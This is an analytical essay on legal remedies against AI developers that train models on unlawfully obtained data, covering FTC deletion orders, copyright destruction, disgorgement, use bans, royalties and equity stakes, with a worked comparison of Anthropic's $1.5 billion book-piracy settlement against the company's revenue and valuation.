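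Developers may also doubt that anyone would catch them keeping a copy. Everalbum and Ring had to prove deletion with sworn statements. Lying in one is perjury, and a company that breaks a final FTC order can face civil penalties even if it paid nothing for the original violation. The Everalbum order also lets the FTC inspect records, interview staff and pose as a customer. These powers help if a former employee reports a hidden copy, but an inspector cannot tell from an empty folder whether the weights are stored elsewhere. An outside assessor had to review Ring's privacy programme every two years, but the required proof that Ring had deleted the models was its own statement.

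Even an honest developer may have to keep a model it has been ordered to delete. The Everalbum order let the company retain material it needed to preserve as evidence in pending litigation. Under a similar rule, a developer facing lawsuits from many publishers might have to store its weights for years. An order could forbid the developer to use the weights in the meantime, but someone would have to check that it obeyed.

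The FTC's orders covered narrow tools, such as systems for scoring personalities or recognising faces, and none required a company to delete a leading general-purpose model. The unlawful data was often the main reason those tools existed. Alexa came closest to a leading model in scale, but Amazon kept the speech models it had already trained.

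## Would a court destroy a leading model, and what could it order instead?

The FTC's deletion orders would have far bigger consequences if they applied to a general-purpose model. Their wording covers any model developed "in whole or in part" from unlawful data, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule.

He illustrates the scale with Shakespeare. The complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion, so Shakespeare made up perhaps 0.000009% of the training data. These are estimates for a model OpenAI has since replaced. Shakespeare is out of copyright, but if training on the plays had been unlawful, OpenAI would have had to destroy GPT-4 under the FTC's wording, even though the model could have written code and translated documents about as well without them. A single unlawful 500-word blog post would have had the same effect. Wilf-Townsend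 argues that under such a rule it would make no sense to invest in these models, even if they were a large net benefit to society.

Real claims cover more material. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers are suing OpenAI over 10.8 million works. If those works averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would still equal only about 0.08% of GPT-4's reported training data. They may be more valuable than their volume suggests, since models seem to learn disproportionately from professional writing. A publisher asking for deletion would have to rely on that argument.

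### What an American court would ask

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. It asked the court to order the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM [large language model] models and training sets" that incorporate its works (complaint quoted in Mukherjee and Chang). The photo agency Getty Images and the publisher Ziff Davis have made similar demands in their own lawsuits.

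The Times relied on section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, which lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of the printing plates, moulds and other articles that could be used to make more. A model that can output a newspaper article nearly word for word is arguably equivalent to a printing plate. The section also allows "other reasonable disposition" of the material, so a judge who finds destruction too harsh can order something milder.

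Judges don't have to order destruction even if the section applies. Wilf-Townsend explains that they use the ordinary four-factor test for a permanent injunction. They ask whether the plaintiff has suffered irreparable injury, whether money would be inadequate compensation, whether the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an injunction, and whether one would serve the public interest.

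The first two factors are hard to satisfy for a publisher that sells licences to AI developers, because the licence fee suggests that money can make up for the loss. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) claims "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages", so the newspaper can evidently put a price on much of its injury. Its best answer is that the infringement is continuing, since courts sometimes grant an injunction because the plaintiff would otherwise have to keep monitoring the defendant and suing again.

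For the balance of hardships, Wilf-Townsend looks to disputes over large buildings that stand partly on a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand and make its owner pay for the strip of land if the intrusion is small, removal would be very expensive and the owner didn't know about the intrusion when building. A developer could be in a similar position if it bought a huge dataset from a supplier that had promised everything in it was lawful. A developer that knowingly copied pirated books would have a much weaker case, because courts are far less forgiving of people who knew they were building on someone else's property.

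The public interest would probably favour OpenAI. In a September 2026 brief supporting fair use, the United States (2026) warned that a mistaken ruling would hold back scientific progress and American prosperity. It cited an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture in geometry and Anthropic's work on protein design. The brief concerns whether training is lawful, but OpenAI could make the same argument against destroying a model. Many businesses that use these models every day would also lose them through no fault of their own.

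Wilf-Townsend says judges should first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. They often won't need an exact figure. For example, John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* plainly contributed little to GPT-4's value, while Cambridge Analytica's algorithm probably owed most of its value to Facebook data. If the unlawful data accounts for most of the value, he considers deletion appropriate. Otherwise, the judge should consider how blameworthy the developer was, how much harm the model would go on causing, and whether a milder order would work. He gives Amazon as an example of blameworthy conduct. The FTC alleged that over several years Amazon repeatedly discovered it was not deleting Alexa users' location data on request, and each time failed to fix the problem.

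Making deletion depend on blame is good for deterrence. A developer that knows it is probably breaking the law can still change its plans, and the threat of deletion gives it a strong reason to do so. A developer that has already taken reasonable care can respond to the same threat only by spending more on checks or by not training the model.

The outcome of this test for the Times is hard to predict. In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) named the newspaper's lawsuit as one in which deletion was likely to be disproportionate. In a longer 2025 article, he is more open to deletion, writing that it might be justified if OpenAI infringed copyright in huge portions of its training data. He also writes that the combined harm to many people with small claims may outweigh the developer's hardship, and suggests that they sue as a group.

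No court has yet had to decide whether to destroy a leading model. PPC Land reports that on September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of news organisations asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on the main questions, including fair use, before any jury trial. He had not ruled by the beginning of November. A judge can order destruction under section 503(b) only as part of a final judgment, which could be years away. GPT-4 was one of OpenAI's leading models when the Times sued, and OpenAI has already retired it from ChatGPT.

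### Do the weights contain copies?

Section 503(b) fits a model best if its weights contain copies of the plaintiff's work or can readily produce them. According to PPC Land, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one per 830,000 logs. That figure measures how often users received copies, and the weights may be able to produce many more. If so, they could be treated like a printing plate, even if users rarely receive copies. But a judge might hesitate to destroy a model that people use overwhelmingly for other purposes.

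In November 2025, courts in Germany and England reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights can count as a copy of the works it was trained on. The music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. The Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics. It held that this counted as copying, even though the text existed only as numbers spread across the weights, because the model could turn those numbers back into the lyrics.

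In London, Getty Images argued that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was itself an "infringing copy" that the company had brought into Britain. The High Court rejected that argument because the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about training, since it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the model in the Munich case could recite the works in dispute, while the one in the London case, on the evidence, did not contain them. Neither ruling came from its country's highest court, and neither would bind an American judge.

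If the weights contain an unlawful copy, keeping them may be a continuing violation. The developer would then need a licence or have to remove the copy from the weights, and it wouldn't be enough to pay for past conduct or filter the model's output. If the weights contain no copy, the violation may have ended with the training, and the developer has a much stronger argument for keeping the model. Even under the Munich court's reasoning, which covers only the memorised lyrics, a developer that managed to remove the nine songs could keep everything else the model had learned.

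### Who would bear the loss?

The legal scholar Christina Lee (2025) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that deletion often hurts the wrong people. One company may collect the data, another may train a model on it, and thousands of others may build products on that model. If the data collector broke the law but assured the developer that the data was collected legally, deletion destroys the developer's property and costs the collector almost nothing.

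Lee's main example is Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain whose face recognition system flagged innocent customers. Rite Aid had obtained the system from other companies and wasn't in the business of developing models, so it lost little or nothing when the FTC ordered it to delete any models built from its photos. The order also didn't address the main problem, which was how the company had used the system. Even a perfectly accurate model would not have fixed this, because Rite Aid had put the system mostly in stores in areas where white people were not the largest group, and its staff sometimes took harsher action than the system recommended.

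Deletion can also harm other businesses that rely on the model. Suppose one company uses a language model to screen job applicants and another uses the same model to summarise emails. If the screening tool discriminates against women and a court orders the developer to destroy the model, the email tool stops working too. Lee compares the second company to someone who innocently benefits from another person's wrong. Such a person owes only the smallest amount that restitution law allows.

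This is a strong objection to deleting a widely used model without warning, but a weaker defence for a developer that says it trusted its suppliers. If ignorance always protected developers, they would have good reason to buy data from companies that break the law without asking questions, and they could benefit much as Clarifai did from OkCupid's broken promise to its users. A court could reduce this incentive by treating developers as innocent only if they had made reasonable checks.

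Lee also distinguishes deleting a model because its data was unlawful from deleting it because its use is harmful, which she sees as closer to a product recall. Amazon once built a hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The company tried to correct the tool, could not be sure it had succeeded, and scrapped it. Lee thinks an order to destroy the tool would have been reasonable, since it had only one likely use and would probably have discriminated.

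A recall of a product with many good uses can start with a milder step, such as a warning or a repair. Similarly, if a developer released a model unsafely, a court could order the developer to withdraw it until they add the missing safeguards. That would usually make more sense than destroying the model, because the developer may have produced the weights lawfully.

### The case for deletion

A court that orders deletion doesn't have to put a price on the gain. If most of a model's value came from a violation, a judge can order the developer to delete the model without deciding whether it is worth $2 billion or $3 billion. On the legal site Jotwell, Margot Kaminski reviews both scholars' work and warns that Wilf-Townsend's test could undo this advantage, because a judge would again have to work out how much of the value came from the unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend would presumably reply that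 a rough estimate is enough. A rough estimate is enough for one novel or for Cambridge Analytica, but it may not be for millions of newspaper articles.

A court that judges the importance of data by its volume could overestimate or underestimate it. Lee gives the example of CoCounsel, a legal assistant that Thomson Reuters says is based on GPT-4 and further trained on more than 30,000 legal questions. Those questions are a tiny fraction of all the data behind the product, but they probably provide much of its value to lawyers. If someone had collected them unlawfully, deleting the specialised model could be proportionate, even though deleting GPT-4 would not be.

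Deletion also prevents a model from causing further harm, while damages only compensate people for past harm. Researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT, and language models have disclosed people's names and addresses in similar tests. A model can also do harm without revealing its training data. Wilf-Townsend notes that a model trained on private information may infer the health or sexual orientation of someone whose data was never in the training set.

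These are good reasons to delete a face recognition model that a company built from unlawfully obtained photographs. They are much weaker reasons to delete a general-purpose model, because most of what it does harms nobody and a court can often order the developer to fix the harmful part. But filters and further training can make a harmful output rare without ruling it out, and Wilf-Townsend accepts that judges may sometimes prefer deletion just because it is easier to supervise.

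### A threat that is hard to carry out

A developer deciding whether to break the law has to consider how likely a judge is to order deletion. Suppose the order would cover all its current models, and losing them would cost it $50 billion. With the odds and delay used earlier, each dollar of penalty counts as about 17 cents when the developer makes its decision. The threat then outweighs a $2 billion gain only if the developer sees at least a 23% chance that a judge who has found a violation would order deletion.

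For a leading model, 23% looks too high. The losses that would make deletion deter the developer would also count against ordering it when a court balances the hardships. A more valuable model usually has more customers, which also increases the public interest in keeping it. Deletion is therefore a more credible threat against a small company with one specialised product than against the developers with the most to gain from a violation.

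Even if a court is unlikely to order a model destroyed, the risk can produce a large settlement. A developer that has lost on liability and sees a 5% chance of losing $50 billion should be willing to pay up to $2.5 billion to remove the risk, even to a plaintiff that lost only $2 million. Wilf-Townsend calls this a holdup problem, because anyone with a valid claim can in effect tax the developer's continued existence. The payment also need not bear any relation to the violation. When the developer is deciding whether to go ahead, the prospect of a $2.5 billion settlement counts as only about $430 million. That is too little to deter a violation worth $2 billion, but enough to deter a cautious developer from a lawful project whose legal status is uncertain.

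A private plaintiff that wins a destruction order may not want the model destroyed, because it could instead charge the developer most of the model's worth for permission to keep it. Wilf-Townsend finds this acceptable if most of the model's value comes from the plaintiff's rights. A regulator couldn't easily make the same deal, because it would be selling permission to keep profiting from a violation. A private plaintiff's threat to seek destruction is therefore believable whenever a judge might grant the order, but a regulator's is believable only if the regulator is also willing to see the model destroyed.

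### Taking the profits

A judge who won't destroy a leading model has several other options, which remove very different amounts of the developer's gain. Take the developer that gained $2 billion from a violation and faces judgment four years later, when the gain has grown to $3.5 billion. Suppose $0.5 billion of this is net profit, $2 billion is the value of successor models, and $1 billion is the value of the customers, investment and know-how it gained by being early. The original weights are worth about $8 million.

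Disgorgement is the obvious way to take the profit, but the Supreme Court has limited it. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), it ruled that an award may not exceed the gains left when "both the receipts and payments are taken into account", as quoted in Venable's *Disgorgement in the Wake of Liu v. SEC* (2020). Courts must therefore deduct legitimate expenses. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, they may refuse if a business's entire profit results from the wrong. That exception might have covered a company like Cambridge Analytica, but it would be hard to apply to a developer that trained mostly on lawful data.

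*Sripetch v. SEC* (2026) removed a different obstacle. The SEC had sought more than $4.1 million from Ongkaruck Sripetch, and the Supreme Court rejected his argument that he owed nothing because no investor had lost money. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement* (2026) explains that courts of equity have traditionally preferred to take away a wrongdoer's gain, even if the victim is no worse off financially. If judges apply this reasoning outside securities law, it will help people who can't prove that a developer's use of their photos or messages caused them a loss.

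It would help much less with unlawful conduct. The Court assumed that disgorgement must still be for victims, and it based its reasoning on gains from invading someone's legally protected interests. A developer that releases a model without required safeguards may have invaded nobody's interests until the model hurts someone. The Court also left open whether the SEC can obtain disgorgement when it has no practical way to pay the money to victims. Justice Thomas argued that defendants have a right to a jury trial before disgorgement. *Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement in Sripetch, But Jury Question Looms* (Baker and Erroll, 2026) reads his opinion as an invitation to bring that challenge. More jury trials would probably cause more delay.

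The plaintiff must also connect the profit to the violation. The SEC conceded this in *Sripetch*, according to Bloomberg Tax's *What the SEC Gave Up to Win Its Supreme Court Disgorgement Case*. A developer can then argue that its profit came from its engineers, its chips and its lawful data. Copyright owners are in a better position, because the Copyright Act makes the infringer prove which part of its profit came from something other than the infringement. This matters a great deal because nobody can yet measure the contribution of particular training data very well, and the party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is unclear.

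In the example, disgorgement under *Liu* takes at most $0.5 billion of the $3.5 billion. If the developer had spent everything it earned on training new models, disgorgement might take nothing. Lee quotes a wider measure from an influential summary of American restitution law, which defines the wrongdoer's profit as "the net increase in the assets of the wrongdoer" attributable to the wrong. Successor models are assets, so a court using this definition could in principle charge a loss-making developer for their value. The court would then have to estimate how much of that value came from the violation, which deletion was supposed to make unnecessary.

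### Banning use for a time

Under trade secret law, if a company steals a rival's design, a court can bar it from using the design for as long as it would have needed to develop one lawfully. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 1965 appeals court decision that upheld such a ban, and they propose the same remedy for models. Under their proposal, a developer that avoided a year of licence negotiations would be barred from using its model for a year.

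This "head-start" ban suits unlawful conduct particularly well. If a developer releases a model six months before its safeguards are ready, a six-month ban takes back roughly what it gained, and nobody has to estimate the dollar value of the head start or of a disaster that hasn't happened.

However, the ban has to come early. If a model's remaining value halves every six months, a one-year ban takes three-quarters of the value left when it begins. A ban at release would be a severe penalty, but one that began four years later would take only about $6 million of the $3.5 billion. Banning the developer's current models would take far more, perhaps enough to bankrupt a company with close competitors, and would also interrupt service for all its customers.

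A court can issue a preliminary injunction before trial, but the plaintiff must first show that it is likely to win. That is difficult while fair use remains unsettled. It should be easier if a developer has plainly missed a legal deadline or broken its own published safety commitment, provided the law gives someone the right to seek an injunction.

### Charging a running royalty

A court could also let the developer keep using the model for a fee. Wilf-Townsend describes a compulsory licence under which the developer pays each time the model produces something sufficiently similar to the plaintiff's work. The judge would have to decide how similar is enough, such as 80% or 90% identical text, and someone would have to detect the outputs that qualify. But the developer could choose the cheapest way to stop the copying, and the court wouldn't have to supervise its engineers.

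A fee of this kind would hardly reduce the gain OpenAI keeps. At the rate OpenAI reports, 20 million chats would contain 24 verbatim copies, so even a fee of $1,000 per copy would bring in only $24,000. OpenAI would pay nothing to keep using whatever else its models learned from the articles.

A royalty on revenue would take much more from the developer. If the successor models brought in $10 billion a year, a 2% royalty would cost it $200 million a year, which it would owe even in years when it had no profit to disgorge. Because the payments would rise and fall with revenue, the court wouldn't need to predict what the models will be worth.

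The hard part is setting the royalty rate. If a judge sets it at the price of a licence, the developer keeps its head start, as in the earlier example of the publisher's archive. Wilf-Townsend suggests that courts could set a per-copy fee above the plaintiff's loss when they want to deter copying, and they could do the same with a royalty on revenue. A higher rate could recover most of the $2 billion in successor models over time, but only if the court's order covers those models.

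### Retraining and the successor models

A judge who orders the developer to retrain without the unlawful data could address Lee's concern about innocent customers by letting the old model run until its replacement is ready. But the developer would keep earning from the old model until then. Retraining would remove the data's contribution from weights that are by then worth about $8 million, and the developer would keep nearly all of the $3.5 billion. The cost of retraining would add little to the penalty, because the developer would probably abandon such an old model rather than pay to retrain it.

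To recover most of the gain, a court has to follow it into the successor models. A plaintiff can seldom prove where those came from, because the developer has the records. Mukherjee and Chang would therefore make the developer prove that a later model is clean. Their proposal works in four steps:

1. A court finds that the developer trained the first model unlawfully and has no defence, such as fair use.
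2. The plaintiff produces initial evidence that a later model is "principally derived" from the first. The developer may have started from the first model's weights, distilled it, or relied substantially on its outputs as training data.
3. The court presumes that the later model is tainted.
4. The developer can overcome the presumption with records of independent, lawful training, or by proving that it has retrained the model or removed the first one's influence.

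Patent law already has a rule like this. When a patent covers a manufacturing process that outsiders can't observe, a court can require the manufacturer to prove that it used a different one. Mukherjee and Chang would expect developers to keep licences, lists of their training data, and a history of which weights each model started from. A developer with poor records would lose under their rule but might have kept its models under the FTC's order against Ring.

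The presumption allows a judge to apply a royalty, a ban or a deletion order to the successor models, which in the example exposes another $2 billion of the gain to these remedies. It takes no money from anyone on its own. It would also reduce the incentive to evade the consequences of a violation by distilling one model into the next.

The first step alone may take years, and it is uncertain what "principally derived" means for a model like DeepSeek-V4, whose developer distilled more than ten specialist models into one. If only one specialist had learned from stolen records, the final model might not be principally derived from that specialist. Mukherjee and Chang would let courts target one component of a model that has separate parts, but distillation blends the specialists' skills into a single set of weights. A finding against one developer also wouldn't bind an unrelated company that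 had distilled that developer's model through a customer account.

Courts might not accept the presumption. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that American copyright law has generally lacked such a rule, and that copying during development can lead to a product that doesn't infringe. The legal scholar Mark Lemley has warned that a strict rule could penalise valuable products that copy no protected material. Mukherjee and Chang's fourth step also allows developers to rely on unlearning, which current tests cannot verify with much confidence.

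### Taking a share of the company

A court can't delete a company's customers, investment or know-how, so their value is harder to take away than a model. One American settlement captured part of that value by giving victims a claim on the company. Clearview AI, the face recognition company that France fined, also faced lawsuits from Americans whose photos it had collected without permission, and it couldn't afford a large cash payment. Under a settlement that a federal judge in Chicago approved in March 2025, the victims received a 23% stake, worth about $52 million at the company's January 2024 valuation of $225 million. They would get money if, for example, Clearview went public or was sold, and they had the option to take a share of its revenue instead.

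A stake in the company covers everything that makes the company valuable, including models that nobody can trace. It doesn't lose its value just because the original weights become obsolete, and a company can hand over shares even when it has no cash. In the example, a 23% stake would take about $0.8 billion of the $3.5 billion gain, more than disgorgement would under *Liu*. It would also take 23% of whatever the developer had built lawfully, which works like a fine.

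The size of the stake matters as much as the size of a fine. Deterring the $2 billion violation at the same odds and delay would require giving the victims shares worth about $11.7 billion, roughly a fifth of a $60 billion company. Clearview's owners kept 77% of the company, even though they had built its whole business on the photos.

The settlement also gave the victims a financial interest in Clearview's success, because their stake is worth more when customers pay more to search their faces. Attorneys general from more than 20 states objected to the agreement, partly because it did not do enough to stop Clearview's conduct. A court could combine a stake with an injunction, but it would struggle to impose the stake on a company that refused. Clearview agreed because it had little else to offer, whereas a developer with billions of dollars in cash would rather pay damages and keep its shares.

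## How do actual penalties compare with what developers kept?

A developer with billions of dollars in cash can pay for a violation and continue operating, as Anthropic did. In September 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers over books it had downloaded from pirate websites. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) quotes a lawyer for the authors calling it "the largest known copyright recovery in history". The court papers give the number of books and the price of each, and Anthropic has since published its accounts to sell shares to the public. Together, these figures allow a rough comparison between a real penalty and what the company kept.

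### Bartz v. Anthropic

According to Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, mostly from the online collections LibGen and PiLiMi. It stored them in an internal library that it meant to keep permanently. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

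Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Judge Alsup held that training language models on the books was fair use, as was scanning books that Anthropic had paid for, but that downloading pirated copies to build a library was not. He added that buying a book later would not absolve Anthropic of having stolen it.

The ruling greatly reduces the gain that a court could trace to the violation. If the training was lawful, Anthropic gained from the violation only the money and time it saved by downloading the books instead of buying them. A court that found the training itself unlawful would have to ask how much the books had added to the models.

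Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a jury could decide how much it owed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) divides that sum among 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each before lawyers' fees and other costs. The law allowed between $200 and $150,000 per work. The payment per work is about four times the $750 minimum for ordinary infringement, which is also the most common award in copyright cases. At $150,000 per work, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion, so it paid about 2% of the maximum.

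PYMNTS, a payments news site, cites a Reuters report that damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. That figure probably assumes that many more of the seven million copies would have counted toward damages. The settlement covers only books that had a standard commercial identifying number and whose owners had registered them with the Copyright Office in time. Many of the other copies were duplicates or had no such registration. The payment averages a little over $200 per copy across all the pirated copies.

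More than a dozen authors and publishers objected that the sum was too low. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, replied that they might have lost at trial. Anthropic had also asked an appeals court to stop the authors from suing as a group, and a verdict of many billions could have raised constitutional problems. By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed payment for 91% of the works.

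Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files. One objector also wanted the company to delete its models, but Judge Martínez-Olguín answered that this went beyond the settlement and its available remedies. A judge can approve or reject a class settlement but cannot add terms to it.

Deletion might not have removed much of the gain anyway. Anthropic stated in the settlement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The Associated Press, by contrast, says the company used pirated copies to train Claude. Anthropic's statement is its own account, and it does not cover Books3, a smaller pirated collection it downloaded in early 2021, or models it trained only for research. But if the statement is accurate, the settlement is a poor example of a developer paying a penalty and keeping the stolen value in its weights, because LibGen and PiLiMi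 contributed little or nothing to its commercial models.

The settlement also gave Anthropic no licence for the future. The authors gave up claims about past copying and training, but kept claims about the models' outputs and about anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onwards.

### The settlement next to the company's size

Three days before the authors filed the settlement with the court, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected at least $5 billion in revenue over the following 12 months, and that the settlement was nearly a third of that. Its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026).

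Anthropic has grown very fast since then. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) takes most of its figures from the company's prospectus, the document in which a company describes its finances before selling shares to the public. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and the *Financial Times* reported $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone. At the end of June, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

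Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion and that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, values the company at $1.3 trillion at the day's closing price. The price fell too little during the day to explain the whole difference, so the two valuations are probably based on different share counts. The table uses the lower figure.

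| Measure of Anthropic's size | Amount | The $1.5 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | 33% |
| New funding, September 2025 | $13 billion | 12% |
| Valuation, September 2025 | $183 billion | 0.8% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | 9% |
| Cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | $131.7 billion | 1.1% |
| Value after first day of trading, November 2026 | $1.3 trillion | 0.1% |

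The penalty was a third of a year's revenue for Anthropic, which is heavy by any ordinary standard, but a year later the company was earning that amount about every eight days. Anthropic's trillion-dollar value can't all be attributed to the violation, because that value also depends on its engineers, computing power, other data and what investors expect of AI in general. If Anthropic had bought every one of those books, it might well be worth about the same today.

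Taking away Anthropic's profits would not have cost it more than the settlement did. The company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, but still had an operating loss for the first half of the year. When it signed the settlement, a court that could take only net profits might therefore have found none, even though investors valued the company at $183 billion.

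### Did Anthropic come out ahead?

The answer depends on how Anthropic could have acquired the books lawfully. Under Alsup's ruling, it could have bought and scanned them. If each book cost $30 to buy and scan, a guess that allows for used copies, seven million would have cost $210 million. Some of the pirated copies were duplicates, so Anthropic would have needed fewer. The settlement was at least seven times the estimated cost.

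Adjusted for the delay and the chance of escape in the worked example, $1.5 billion is equivalent to about $257 million when the developer decides. A developer that expected this outcome, and whose only gain was not paying for the books, would have done slightly better to buy them.

But Anthropic also saved time. Buying and scanning millions of books takes months, while downloading them takes days. If having the books early sped up its research even slightly, the time could easily have been worth more than the money. The settlement doesn't show how much the time was worth, because it reflects what each side feared from a trial, and neither side had to prove the value of the downloads.

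The comparison changes if a developer needs the author's permission to train on a book. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per book for a three-year licence, with half going to the author. At that price, licences for the 482,460 works would have cost $2.4 billion, about $900 million more than Anthropic's settlement, although a licence also covers future training and the settlement doesn't. Whether $1.5 billion was a severe penalty therefore depends largely on whether training on a lawfully bought book is fair use, which other courts have yet to decide.

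Anthropic could not have paid a $1.5 billion penalty when it started downloading. Its first large funding round, announced in May 2021, raised $124 million, about a twelfth of that amount. It had enough to pay in 2025 because it had succeeded, and the authors would have recovered very little if it had failed. For a young company, a penalty like this works more like a tax on success than a threat of ruin, so it deters much less.

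Paying in instalments reduced the burden further. AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists four instalments, the last due in September 2027. At the 15% discount rate used throughout, the whole settlement was equivalent to about $0.7 billion in mid-2021, even for a company certain it would have to pay.

### Copyright cases since the settlement

The dispute over pirated books continues despite the settlement. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the final approval, and CADE Project's *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors* notes that some authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement are suing Anthropic separately. These plaintiffs can ask for up to $150,000 per book. Owners withdrew only about 1,800 works in time, so they could win at most about $270 million for those works.

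Meta faces a similar claim. It had to disclose internal emails in a court case, and according to Fortune, they suggest that it knowingly used LibGen too. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on 13 authors' books was fair use, because the authors had offered too little evidence that it damaged the market for their work. He said that other authors with better evidence might win. The part of the case about how Meta obtained and shared the files is still active, according to the National Law Review, so no court has yet decided what Meta must pay, if anything.

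Google, Midjourney, Perplexity and OpenAI are also defending copyright suits (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month. Harfield writes for the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners. On October 29, 2026, the Alliance filed a brief in the combined litigation against OpenAI, asking the court to stop what the group calls stealing.

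Some music companies have settled for undisclosed sums, and one settlement went further than Anthropic's. In November 2025 Warner Music ended its lawsuit against Suno, whose models generate songs from written descriptions. The companies announced that in 2026 Suno would launch new models trained on licensed music and then retire its existing ones. Warner thus negotiated something close to a deletion order, but Suno could keep running the old models until the new ones were ready, and it kept its customers and know-how.

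Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how some copyright doctrines apply to training (quoted in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). Investors who read that warning still bought $81.3 billion of shares. They may have judged the risk small, either in itself or relative to the company's prospects.

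### Two fines that left the technology in place

The same pattern appeared before large language models, in two cases that the FTC settled in 2019, when it had not yet begun to order companies to delete models.

Google's YouTube tracked viewers of children's channels and used the data to target ads at them without asking their parents. In September 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million, with $136 million going to the FTC and $34 million to the state of New York. It was by far the largest penalty anyone had paid under COPPA, the children's privacy law. Based on the 2019 revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, later reported, Google took in that much in about nine hours, and YouTube took in that much from advertising alone in about four days.

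Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued in his dissent that the fine let Google profit from breaking the law. Google would also keep algorithms that the children's data had helped improve, and deleting the data could not reverse that improvement.

Chopra was right about what the settlement let Google keep, but even he could not say how much it was worth. Children's viewing was one part of an enormous amount of data, and an advertising algorithm trained without it might have performed almost as well on adults. Comparing the settlement with a few hours of Google's revenue has the same weakness as the comparison with Anthropic's share price, since most of that revenue had nothing to do with children's videos.

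The FTC's fine against Facebook was far larger. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, for violating a 2012 FTC order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had misled tens of millions of users about face recognition. The 2019 order required Facebook to get users' consent for new uses of face recognition but did not make the company destroy the technology.

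Facebook's share price rose in July when the first reports of its $5 billion fine appeared. The rise is weaker evidence that the fine was too small than people often claim. Facebook had already told investors to expect a penalty of up to $5 billion, so they mainly learned that it would not be larger.

In November 2021 Facebook shut down its face recognition system and promised to delete face data on more than a billion people. The FTC's fine probably contributed little to this decision. Earlier that year a judge had approved Facebook's $650 million settlement of a suit under an Illinois privacy law, which lets people claim at least $1,000 for each violation without proving a loss. The *New York Times* reported that the company would still keep DeepFace, the software behind the system.

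### The highest fines the law allows

The maximum penalty regulators could win influences the settlements they negotiate. For AI developers, that maximum varies enormously between laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set it as a dollar amount, while the European Union's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) set it as a share of the company's worldwide revenue.

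The table calculates each maximum fine for Anthropic, first using its 2025 revenue and then using an annual revenue rate of $65 billion. Anthropic had passed that rate by the end of July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. The last column shows how long a company would take to earn revenue equal to the fine at the $65 billion rate.

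| Law | Highest fine | At $4.6 billion a year | At $65 billion a year | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| AI Act (EU), general-purpose models | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $138 million | $1.95 billion | 11 days |
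| GDPR (EU) | 4% of revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher | $184 million | $2.6 billion | 15 days |

With the odds and delay used earlier, a $1 million fine outweighs only gains of up to about $170,000. A developer could gain more than that by releasing a model one day early. The California and New York ceilings apply to each violation, so a developer that broke ten requirements might owe ten times as much, but even that is negligible for a company of Anthropic's size. The fine alone therefore cannot explain why large developers obey these statutes.

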